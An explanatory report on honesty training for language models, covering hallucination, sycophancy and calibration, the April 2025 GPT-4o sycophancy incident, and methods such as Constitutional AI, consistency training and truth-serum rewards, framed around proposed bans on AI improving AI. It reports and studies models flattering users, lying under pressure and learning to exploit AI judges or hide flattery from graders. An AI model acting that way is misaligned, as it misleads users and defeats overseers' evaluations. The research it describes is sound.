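# Honesty training with AI feedback and whether it can count as safety-only

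## What honesty training changes in a model, and why a ban might exempt it

Honesty training aims to make a language model invent fewer facts, flatter its users less and state its confidence accurately. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Developers now use other AI models for much of the grading in this training, because they work faster than people and cost less. People act on what a model tells them, so the results matter both for safety and commercially. If someone proposes to ban AI systems from improving AI systems, legislators have to decide whether honesty training is safety work, product improvement, or both.

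### Hallucination, sycophancy and overconfidence

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such errors to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns from a large body of text, but no pattern in that text predicts a birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after this stage. Later training should remove these errors, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a blind guess at a birthday, right about one time in 365, scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

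Sycophancy is bending an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear. For example, a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, the user replies "Are you sure? I thought it was Sydney", and the model apologizes and switches to Sydney. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) applies the label only when the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward that cue, and the response loses what the paper calls epistemic integrity, meaning grounding in truth, evidence and proper correction. Under this definition, a model is not sycophantic just for being warm, agreeing with a user who is right, or changing an answer when the user brings new evidence.

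A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, as when it marks each of a hundred answers "90% sure" and gets sixty of them right.

These examples involve three properties that people often confuse. Accuracy is the share of all questions asked that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers incorrectly. A declined question counts as neither right nor wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The overconfident model above could become perfectly calibrated by writing "60% sure" next to each of the same hundred answers, without becoming any more accurate.

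A model is honest when it states what it represents as true, whether or not it is true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, and count a lie when the model contradicts that belief under pressure. A model that has the wrong poverty rate for the United States and reports it faithfully is still honest. It is dishonest if it has the right figure but puts a false one in a press release because the prompt gave it a reason to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, and warns that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

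The term "honesty training" covers more than honesty in the strict sense. Much of this work aims to reduce hallucination, and a model can hallucinate without contradicting anything it represents as true.

### How an AI judge comes to train a model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and in the process it learns grammar and acquires most of its knowledge. Post-training shapes how it behaves, including whether it follows instructions, what it refuses, and how it handles questions it cannot answer.

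The standard post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer samples two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The developer then uses tens of thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer a person would pick and to score any answer. The main model writes many more answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Where a program can check an answer, as in arithmetic, the developer can skip the preference model and use the result of the check as the score.

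With AI feedback, a model called the AI judge makes the comparison that a person used to make. With synthetic data, a program or a model generates the training examples that people used to write. Both techniques had precursors, but *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, is usually cited for the combined method. *Constitutional AI* targeted harmful answers rather than false ones, but later honesty training uses the same method.

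The method had two phases. In the first, the researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out bad behavior, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. Its answers were usually harmful. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. They repeated this four times per prompt, each time drawing an instruction at random from a set of 16 principles, the "constitution". Finally, they trained a fresh pretrained model on the rewrites. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest.

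In the second phase, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and the two answers, and the probabilities it assigned to options A and B became the label. Bai and colleagues mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as usual. People supplied every label for helpfulness, but only the principles and a few worked examples for harmlessness.

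Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels, without a great loss of helpfulness. With too much training, however, the models became overly harsh or fell into boilerplate, telling people who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The trained model learns to produce whatever the scoring model rates highly, so training with an AI judge of honesty can fail in the same way.

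Bai and colleagues described their method as training "through self-improvement", which is close to the phrase legislators now use. They also pointed out that the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, already relies on an AI system, because the reward comes from a preference model and not directly from a person. Legislators who ban AI feedback would therefore need to decide whether a model that imitates human choices counts. The researchers' motives were also mixed. They wanted a way to supervise AI systems that might become too capable for humans to check, but they also wanted an assistant that stopped giving evasive answers and a way to change its training goals without waiting for new human labels.

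### One hundred questions

To illustrate the measurement problem, suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Its developer then trains two copies of the model. One gets abstention training, which teaches it to decline when it is likely to be wrong. The other gets training that adds new knowledge.

| | Right (accuracy) | Wrong (error rate) | Declined | Share of given answers that are right | Right minus wrong |
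|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| After abstention training | 57 | 13 | 30 | 81% | 44 |
| After gaining knowledge | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |

New knowledge improves every column that can improve. Abstention training is harder to classify. It lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%, so the model got worse if capability means accuracy. But if capability means a low error rate, or being right when it does answer, the model improved more than it would have with ten more correct answers.

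A scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers falls between these positions. Under such a rule, a right answer might earn one point, a declined question nothing, and a wrong answer might lose a fraction of a point. The abstaining model outscores the original once the penalty exceeds a ninth of a point, and outscores the better-informed model once the penalty is a little over three-quarters of a point. Which training produced the more capable model thus depends on how much harm an error does, which is greater in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz.

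Under a stricter definition, capability is what the model could get right if it had to answer every question. If the abstaining model had to answer the 30 questions it declined, and nothing else had changed, it would get 3 right and 27 wrong. Its total would return to 60 right and 40 wrong, so by this definition it has neither gained nor lost capability.

Customers would still notice the difference. If a firm passes the 30 declined questions to a specialist who answers them all correctly, it ends up with 87 right answers, and the specialist has handled only 30 questions. With the original model, the firm can't tell which 40 answers to send to the specialist.

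Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short article published with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model has slightly higher overall accuracy, but the newer one is right in about 46% of the answers it gives, against 24% for the older. Because these are two separate models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one kind of training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes closer by testing a single model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training that rewarded "I don't know" as highly as a right answer. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, another factual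 test. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy fell slightly.

### Elicitation and new knowledge

In the invented example, the model would have got most of the 30 declined questions wrong. Had it declined 30 at random, it would have lost about 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would have stayed at 60%. The model therefore had some way of picking out questions it was likely to get wrong, and it matters where that ability came from.

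Elicitation is training that makes a model use knowledge it already has, rather than giving it new knowledge. Abstention training, which teaches a model to say "I don't know", seems to be largely elicitation. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found signals in a model's internal activity of how likely its answer is to be correct, so training can connect an existing signal to those words. OpenAI adds that good calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to work out how confident to be in its answer.

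Adding knowledge in post-training is a different task and can make a model hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues mention a 2024 result by Gekhman and others, in which training a model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

Elicitation can raise a model's accuracy without adding knowledge, which makes it harder for lawmakers to separate better elicitation from new knowledge. The model that abandoned Canberra for Sydney had the right answer and gave it up under mild pressure. Training it to hold its ground raises its accuracy whenever a user wrongly pushes back, although it learns no geography. The bottom row of the table is ambiguous for the same reason, since ten more right answers could come from ten new facts or from ten the model already knew but had failed to use.

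Elicitation adds no capability if capability means stored knowledge, but the ten extra answers count as added capability if the word means what a system does when somebody uses it. The second definition seems more natural for a rule about dangerous AI systems, since a latent skill does no harm until something brings it out. But people who hold the first can reasonably reply that if a little training can bring a skill out, the developer had in effect already built it.

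### The exemption question

The question is now practical because several proposals target AI systems that improve AI systems. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, was planning a bill in September to ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which relied on CNBC's account of a summary. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes "No AIs improving other AIs" in its safety conditions. *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, would restrict improvements to the methods for creating frontier models "that would improve model capabilities".

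Any of these, read broadly, could cover a model that grades another model's honesty. Few supporters of a ban want to stop developers from making models less deceptive, so an exemption for safety work is the obvious amendment. An August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a related idea. It recommends thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would be encouraged to shift staff and computing power to other uses, including research that makes models safer. This plan would redirect resources rather than exempt work from a ban, but it also requires someone to distinguish safety research from other research.

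Honesty training is a good test of whether a ban can exempt safety-only work. It has a plain safety aim, it often relies on AI judges or synthetic data, and it tends to produce a model that customers prefer. Drafters can choose from three basic kinds of rule. A purpose test permits an activity because of its aim. A sole-purpose test permits it only if it serves no other aim. An effect test permits or forbids an activity because of what it does, whatever its aim.

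A purpose test would permit the abstention training in the example if the developer set out to reduce false statements. A sole-purpose test would probably forbid it, because hardly any company would deny that it also wanted a more reliable product. The result of an effect test would depend on the measure the drafters chose. The training would be allowed under a rule against raising accuracy, but not under a rule against raising the share of given answers that are right.

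## How GPT-4o became sycophantic and how OpenAI corrected it

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave details of the training and of the checks that failed.

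### The April 2025 update

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model through further post-training, in which several reward signals score the model's responses. Some signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the updated model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

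An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering reply. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed. The flattering reply starts to win only when the thumbs signal's weight passes 37.5%, so a developer could raise that weight several times without seeing any problem.

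OpenAI's checks before release missed the change. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, as would be expected with a flattering model. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the trial users had responded well. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call.

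The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback required no new training and no AI judge, so a ban on AI improving AI would not have prevented it. Such a ban becomes relevant when a developer wants to keep improving a model without the sycophancy returning.

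### Why preference training rewards agreement

Researchers had found the underlying problem before the April update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) studied 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. The researchers had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, and used the labels to predict which answer the person had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. People also favored truthful answers.

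The researchers also assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they compared a persuasive answer endorsing the error with an answer correcting it. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections gave no explanation and so were unhelpful. When the correction explained the mistake, the preference model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The false answers were unusually strong because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts with the help of a preference model.

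A preference model with this flaw does not always make answers more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the users' mistakes. The answers were even less sycophantic when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the start of the conversation that the preference model scored. An instruction to the preference model can thus reduce sycophancy somewhat without new human ratings.

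Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes the problem worse. They analyze an idealized version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which seeks high reward but penalizes the model for moving far from where it started. The solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

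Here β measures how hard the training pushes toward reward. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, let m₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over the answers that agree with the user and m₀ the average over those that don't. Both averages weight each answer by how often the starting model gives it. Training makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, m₁ is 3 and m₀ is 1. After training, it agrees with probability (0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or about 43%. If it had started at 1%, the same rewards would have raised agreement only to about 3%, because there would have been little agreement to amplify.

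When β is small, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers receive the higher average reward. When β is large, the exponential gives extra weight to extreme scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in rewards to the people who compare answers. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they convert the share of people who prefer the agreeing one into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in its favor. If the average over all pairs is positive, a reward model that fits the data well will favor agreement. The average can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs, but only 2% do in a tenth. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are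 slightly negative, so the reward model favors correction.

To see how often the gap occurs, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each factual question in a set and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then used a reward model to choose the best answer from larger and larger samples. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

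The researchers also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people with a misconception tend to prefer answers that repeat it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. The conjecture would help explain why OpenAI's new signal pushed toward agreement, though neither the company nor the researchers have tested that explanation.

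Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example above, with β equal to 1, the penalty is about 1.1 and agreement returns to 20%. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one produces the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. They have not trained a model with it, so nobody knows how much of the training's other benefit would survive in practice.

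The penalty also requires a way to detect agreement during training. An AI judge could do this, although the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A ban on AI feedback with no exemption could therefore allow the human ratings that encourage sycophancy while forbidding an AI judge that counteracts their effect.

### The stage of training at which sycophancy appears

The penalty only keeps agreement at its starting level, so its usefulness depends on how sycophantic the model already is. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) examines 13 versions of models from five open families, saved at different stages of training. It uses multiple-choice questions to measure two behaviors that other researchers often combine.

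One form of sycophancy is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model tested already did this after pretraining, and shifted its answers more toward a professor's claim than toward a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training changed the size of these shifts but largely preserved which sources had more influence.

The other is giving up a correct answer when the user objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers could test this in three of the pretrained models, which mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained version, even on questions where the two had been equally confident. The released models typically gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user also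 suggested a wrong answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones.

This second behavior was present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Preference training can therefore amplify sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues describe, without being its only source. Developers usually begin preference training from a fine-tuned model, so a penalty that only prevents an increase would leave any sycophancy that fine-tuning had added. The main results come from small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so they may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

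Yao and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers commonly measure sycophancy. Post-training made the models favor their own answers by a much larger margin, so they changed fewer answers than the pretrained models did when a question included a wrong claim, even though the claim still influenced them. A larger margin also makes a model less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user is right. A test that counts only how often a model changes its answer can therefore make a stubborn model look honest.

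### GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy, since changes to a system prompt have a more limited effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use, then used the scores as a reward signal. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), adds that OpenAI trained the model on examples that would normally lead to over-agreement. This approach is related to earlier remedies that used synthetic data.

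OpenAI did not specify who or what assigned the sycophancy scores. It used language models to grade disallowed content and factual errors for the same system card, so an AI judge seems likely. But people may have done some of the grading, or supplied the ratings for a model that did. A regulator enforcing a ban on AI feedback would need this information to decide the case.

On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. The results from real traffic are more persuasive because the fixed prompts resemble the conversations OpenAI used in training. But GPT-5 was a new model that differed from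 GPT-4o in many ways, so it is unclear from these results how much of the fall came from the sycophancy reward.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, worries in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that training against visible flattery teaches a model to flatter in ways people don't notice. He accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term, but thinks the approach will fail in the long term. A lower sycophancy score doesn't rule out hidden flattery, because a grader can penalize only the sycophancy it recognizes.

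OpenAI conceded that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction. It said that GPT-5 had delivered other measurable gains, but gave no figure for satisfaction. Some users do seem to have minded the change. Soon after the launch, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5 to feel more approachable, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that most users "should like GPT-5 better soon", as Search Engine Journal reported. The company had also planned to retire GPT-4o that August, but didn't withdraw it from ChatGPT until February 2026. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at that point, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). Some of GPT-4o's defenders said they missed its emotional depth, which is different from missing its agreement with false beliefs, so we can't infer from their complaints how reducing sycophancy alone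 would affect satisfaction.

Reports on newer models are mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but cautioned about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that correcting sycophancy can go too far. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often complied when a system prompt asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. This failure differs from flattering a user, but it shows that honesty can decline from one of a developer's models to the next. Both reports compare Anthropic's models with each other, and their results cannot be compared with OpenAI's scores.

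### Warmth, accuracy and the reverse case

OpenAI had intended its April update to improve ChatGPT's personality. An experiment published a year later suggests that training for a warmer personality can itself make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 responses from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models on the rewrites, and tested each against its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

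On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on trivia, at 4.9. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 when the message also expressed emotion. On standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. So most of the models seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably.

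Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, to check whether any retraining would raise error rates. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. Warmth therefore probably caused the warm models' extra errors, although the two sets of rewrites may have differed in other ways. The researchers don't claim that every method of making a model warm would have this effect.

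The cold models give only limited support to the idea that training against sycophancy raises accuracy, because two of the three performed much like their originals and the third improved slightly. Coldness is also different from resistance to sycophancy. Whether a model is curt or friendly, it can keep its correct answer of Canberra or switch to Sydney when a user objects.

In earlier work, Sharma and colleagues found that when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27% in the worst-affected of five models. Training that removed this effect would be elicitation. It would recover the accuracy lost in such conversations but would not raise accuracy on neutral questions. This training could therefore pass or fail an effect test that forbids raising accuracy, depending on whether the test questions include pressure from a user.

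### Safety or product quality

OpenAI's stated reasons for correcting sycophancy changed between its first and second accounts. In the first, the company wrote mainly about the experience of using ChatGPT. It said sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and cause distress, and it promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and offer more control over the model's personality. In the second, also filed under "Product", OpenAI described sycophancy as a possible safety concern, citing mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. It also promised to let behavior problems block a launch, as other safety risks do.

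By August OpenAI was presenting the same correction as both a safety measure and a refinement of style. It reported the lower sycophancy scores in the safety challenges part of the GPT-5 system card. In the launch post, it put them under a heading about refining style, next to a statement that GPT-5 used fewer unnecessary emojis. That October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its safety evaluations, as it explained in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

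These statements are compatible, since a model that encourages someone's delusions is both dangerous and a bad product. OpenAI could cite the system card under a purpose test as evidence that it trained GPT-5 against sycophancy for safety. But under a sole-purpose test, a regulator could cite the launch post as evidence that OpenAI also wanted a better product.

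## Synthetic data that teaches models not to defer to users

OpenAI has not published the data it used to make GPT-5 less sycophantic, but other researchers have described similar training in full. Their methods are among the best candidates for a safety-only exemption, because they are meant to stop a model from giving up correct answers to agree with users, without teaching it anything new.

Two measurements help check whether this training works. Neutral accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when the user expresses no view. Accuracy under pressure is the share it answers correctly when the user suggests a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in the neutral condition and 50 under pressure. Training that removed all deference would raise accuracy under pressure to 70% and leave neutral accuracy unchanged. Teaching the model ten more of the answers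 would raise neutral accuracy to 80%.

### A claim and an irrelevant opinion

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) generated 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked Google's Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed. The sums were so obviously wrong that ignorance could hardly explain agreeing with them. When the prompt contained no opinion, every model except the smallest disagreed almost every time. All the models tended to switch to agreeing when the prompt presented the user as a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum.

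To correct this, they wrote a program that generates training examples. It takes labeled text from 17 public datasets and turns it into true or false claims. For example, a film review labeled positive becomes the claim that "this movie is great" is, or is not, positive sentiment. The program then puts the claim into a fixed template in which a user gives a name, an age and a university, professes to have a doctorate in linguistics, agrees or disagrees with the claim, and asks for the model's view. The program picks the user's opinion at random, so the opinion doesn't help predict the right answer and the model does best by ignoring it.

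Before training, the researchers drew 100,000 examples and asked each model about the claims in them, with the user's introduction and opinion deleted. They removed the examples a model got wrong from its training set, so each model trained on a different selection.

The filter matters because a model can learn to ignore a user's opinion only if it can judge the claim some other way. If it can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct label looks random, and the model may learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. The experiments support this explanation. A model with 62 billion parameters rejected nearly all the false sums despite the professor's opinion when trained with the filter, but behaved erratically when trained without it. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum after filtered training. It had classified the bare claims at close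 to chance, so the filter mostly kept claims it had guessed correctly by luck.

The filter also removes the examples most likely to teach the model something new. Wei and colleagues make this point and predict that the training should neither raise nor lower scores on ordinary questions. This makes the training elicitation, in the sense used earlier.

The models trained for only 1,000 steps, on five parts synthetic data to one part ordinary instruction data, which was included so that they would not forget other skills. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user thought, although the training data contained no arithmetic. On questions of opinion with no right answer, such as politics, the models repeated the user's view 4.7%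 to 10.0% less often. This modest improvement was largest on questions worded like the template.

Training on the synthetic data barely changed the models' general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the four models lost between 0.3 and 1.6 points, and the largest model fell from 73.1% to 72.8%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, changes ranged from a 1.0-point loss to a 0.6-point gain. Continuing the models' ordinary training for the same number of steps instead changed scores by as much as 3.6 points, so the researchers treated the smaller changes as noise.

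Every sum in the arithmetic test is false, so a model that disagreed with everything would get full marks. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models could not reliably recognize them even without a user's opinion in the prompt.

A ban on AI feedback might not cover this method, because the labels came from existing datasets and an ordinary program assembled the examples. The model affects the data only during filtering, when its answers determine which examples it trains on.

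### The model's own answer as the target

The filter needs a correct label for every claim. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by using the model's own neutral answer as the target. It adapts a technique from Chua and others.

The researchers first ask the model a two-option question, such as "What is 2+2?", and record its response. They then add a cue to the same question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and train the model to give its recorded response to this version. If the recorded response is wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake when the cue is present. Even if the method worked perfectly and changed nothing else, accuracy with the cue would rise only to the level of accuracy without it.

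They also tried a version that works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. This version trains the model to make its activations on the pressured prompt match those the original model had on the plain one, over the stretch of text that the two prompts share at the end. The quantity it minimizes is the average, over layers and positions in that stretch, of

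‖activation on the pressured prompt − original activation on the plain prompt‖²

The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well, and the first is easier to build into a normal training process.

Irpan and colleagues tested five Google models on MMLU questions, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. With the first version, the rate at which Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, and its accuracy without a suggestion rose from 81.4% to 82.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that was already fairly resistant, went from 86.0% to 89.2% on avoidance, but its accuracy without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. Avoidance is slightly different from accuracy under pressure, because a model can avoid the user's wrong answer by choosing another wrong one.

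Neutral accuracy changed most when, as a comparison, the researchers trained the models on answers written by an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Gemini's neutral accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, and the model became more sycophantic. A rule that stopped developers from using a model's own output, and left them with old data, could therefore make this training worse for safety and for the product.

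Consistency training is hard to classify under a ban on AI improving AI. It adds hardly any knowledge, but a model writes the answers used to train it, which is close to the plain meaning of self-improvement. It would probably be banned under a rule about methods but allowed under a rule about added knowledge.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Both methods so far train a model to imitate a target answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that requires neither correct answers nor a judge. The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 to encourage honest survey answers when nobody can check the truth.

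For each true/false question, which comes with a user's opinion, the model writes 64 responses. Each response gives an answer and forecasts the percentage of people who would answer "true". The training program then scores every response against the other 63 and itself. The reward has two parts:

information score = ln(share of responses giving this answer ÷ share the group forecast for it)

prediction score = −[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

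Here p is the share of the 64 responses that answered "true", and q is the response's own forecast of that share. The group's forecast is a geometric average of the individual forecasts. The information score rewards an answer that is more common than the group expected. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise.

Suppose the user says a false statement is true. Of the 64 responses, 48 answer "false" and 16 agree with the user, and each response includes a forecast that 40% will answer "true". The honest answer scores ln(0.75/0.60), or about +0.22, and the sycophantic answer scores ln(0.25/0.40), or about −0.47. Training then makes "false" more likely, although nobody has told the model which answer is right.

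The result depends on the forecasts. If every response had forecast only 10% "true", the sycophantic answer would have been the surprisingly common one and earned about +0.92. The prediction score is meant to correct such forecasts. The researchers expected sycophancy to rise early in training, before the forecasts improved, and it did in four of their five runs with this kind of reward.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, an honest answer earns more on average than a sycophantic one. The proof assumes responses behave like survey respondents with private beliefs, and it does not show that training will reduce sycophancy.

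In the main experiment, the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and tested it on 100 questions. The share of answers that changed when the user's opinion was present fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without pressure went from 97% to 95%, a difference too small to be meaningful on a test this small.

The result is better supported than the explanation for it. Training on the prediction score alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much, even though that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. The researchers can't explain why. Training on the information score alone failed. Under the ordinary prompt, which asks only for an answer, the share of changed answers rose from 23% to 47%. Under the training prompt, which also asks for a forecast, the model gave the same answer to every question, so its sycophancy score was zero,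 but it got only 49% of the questions right.

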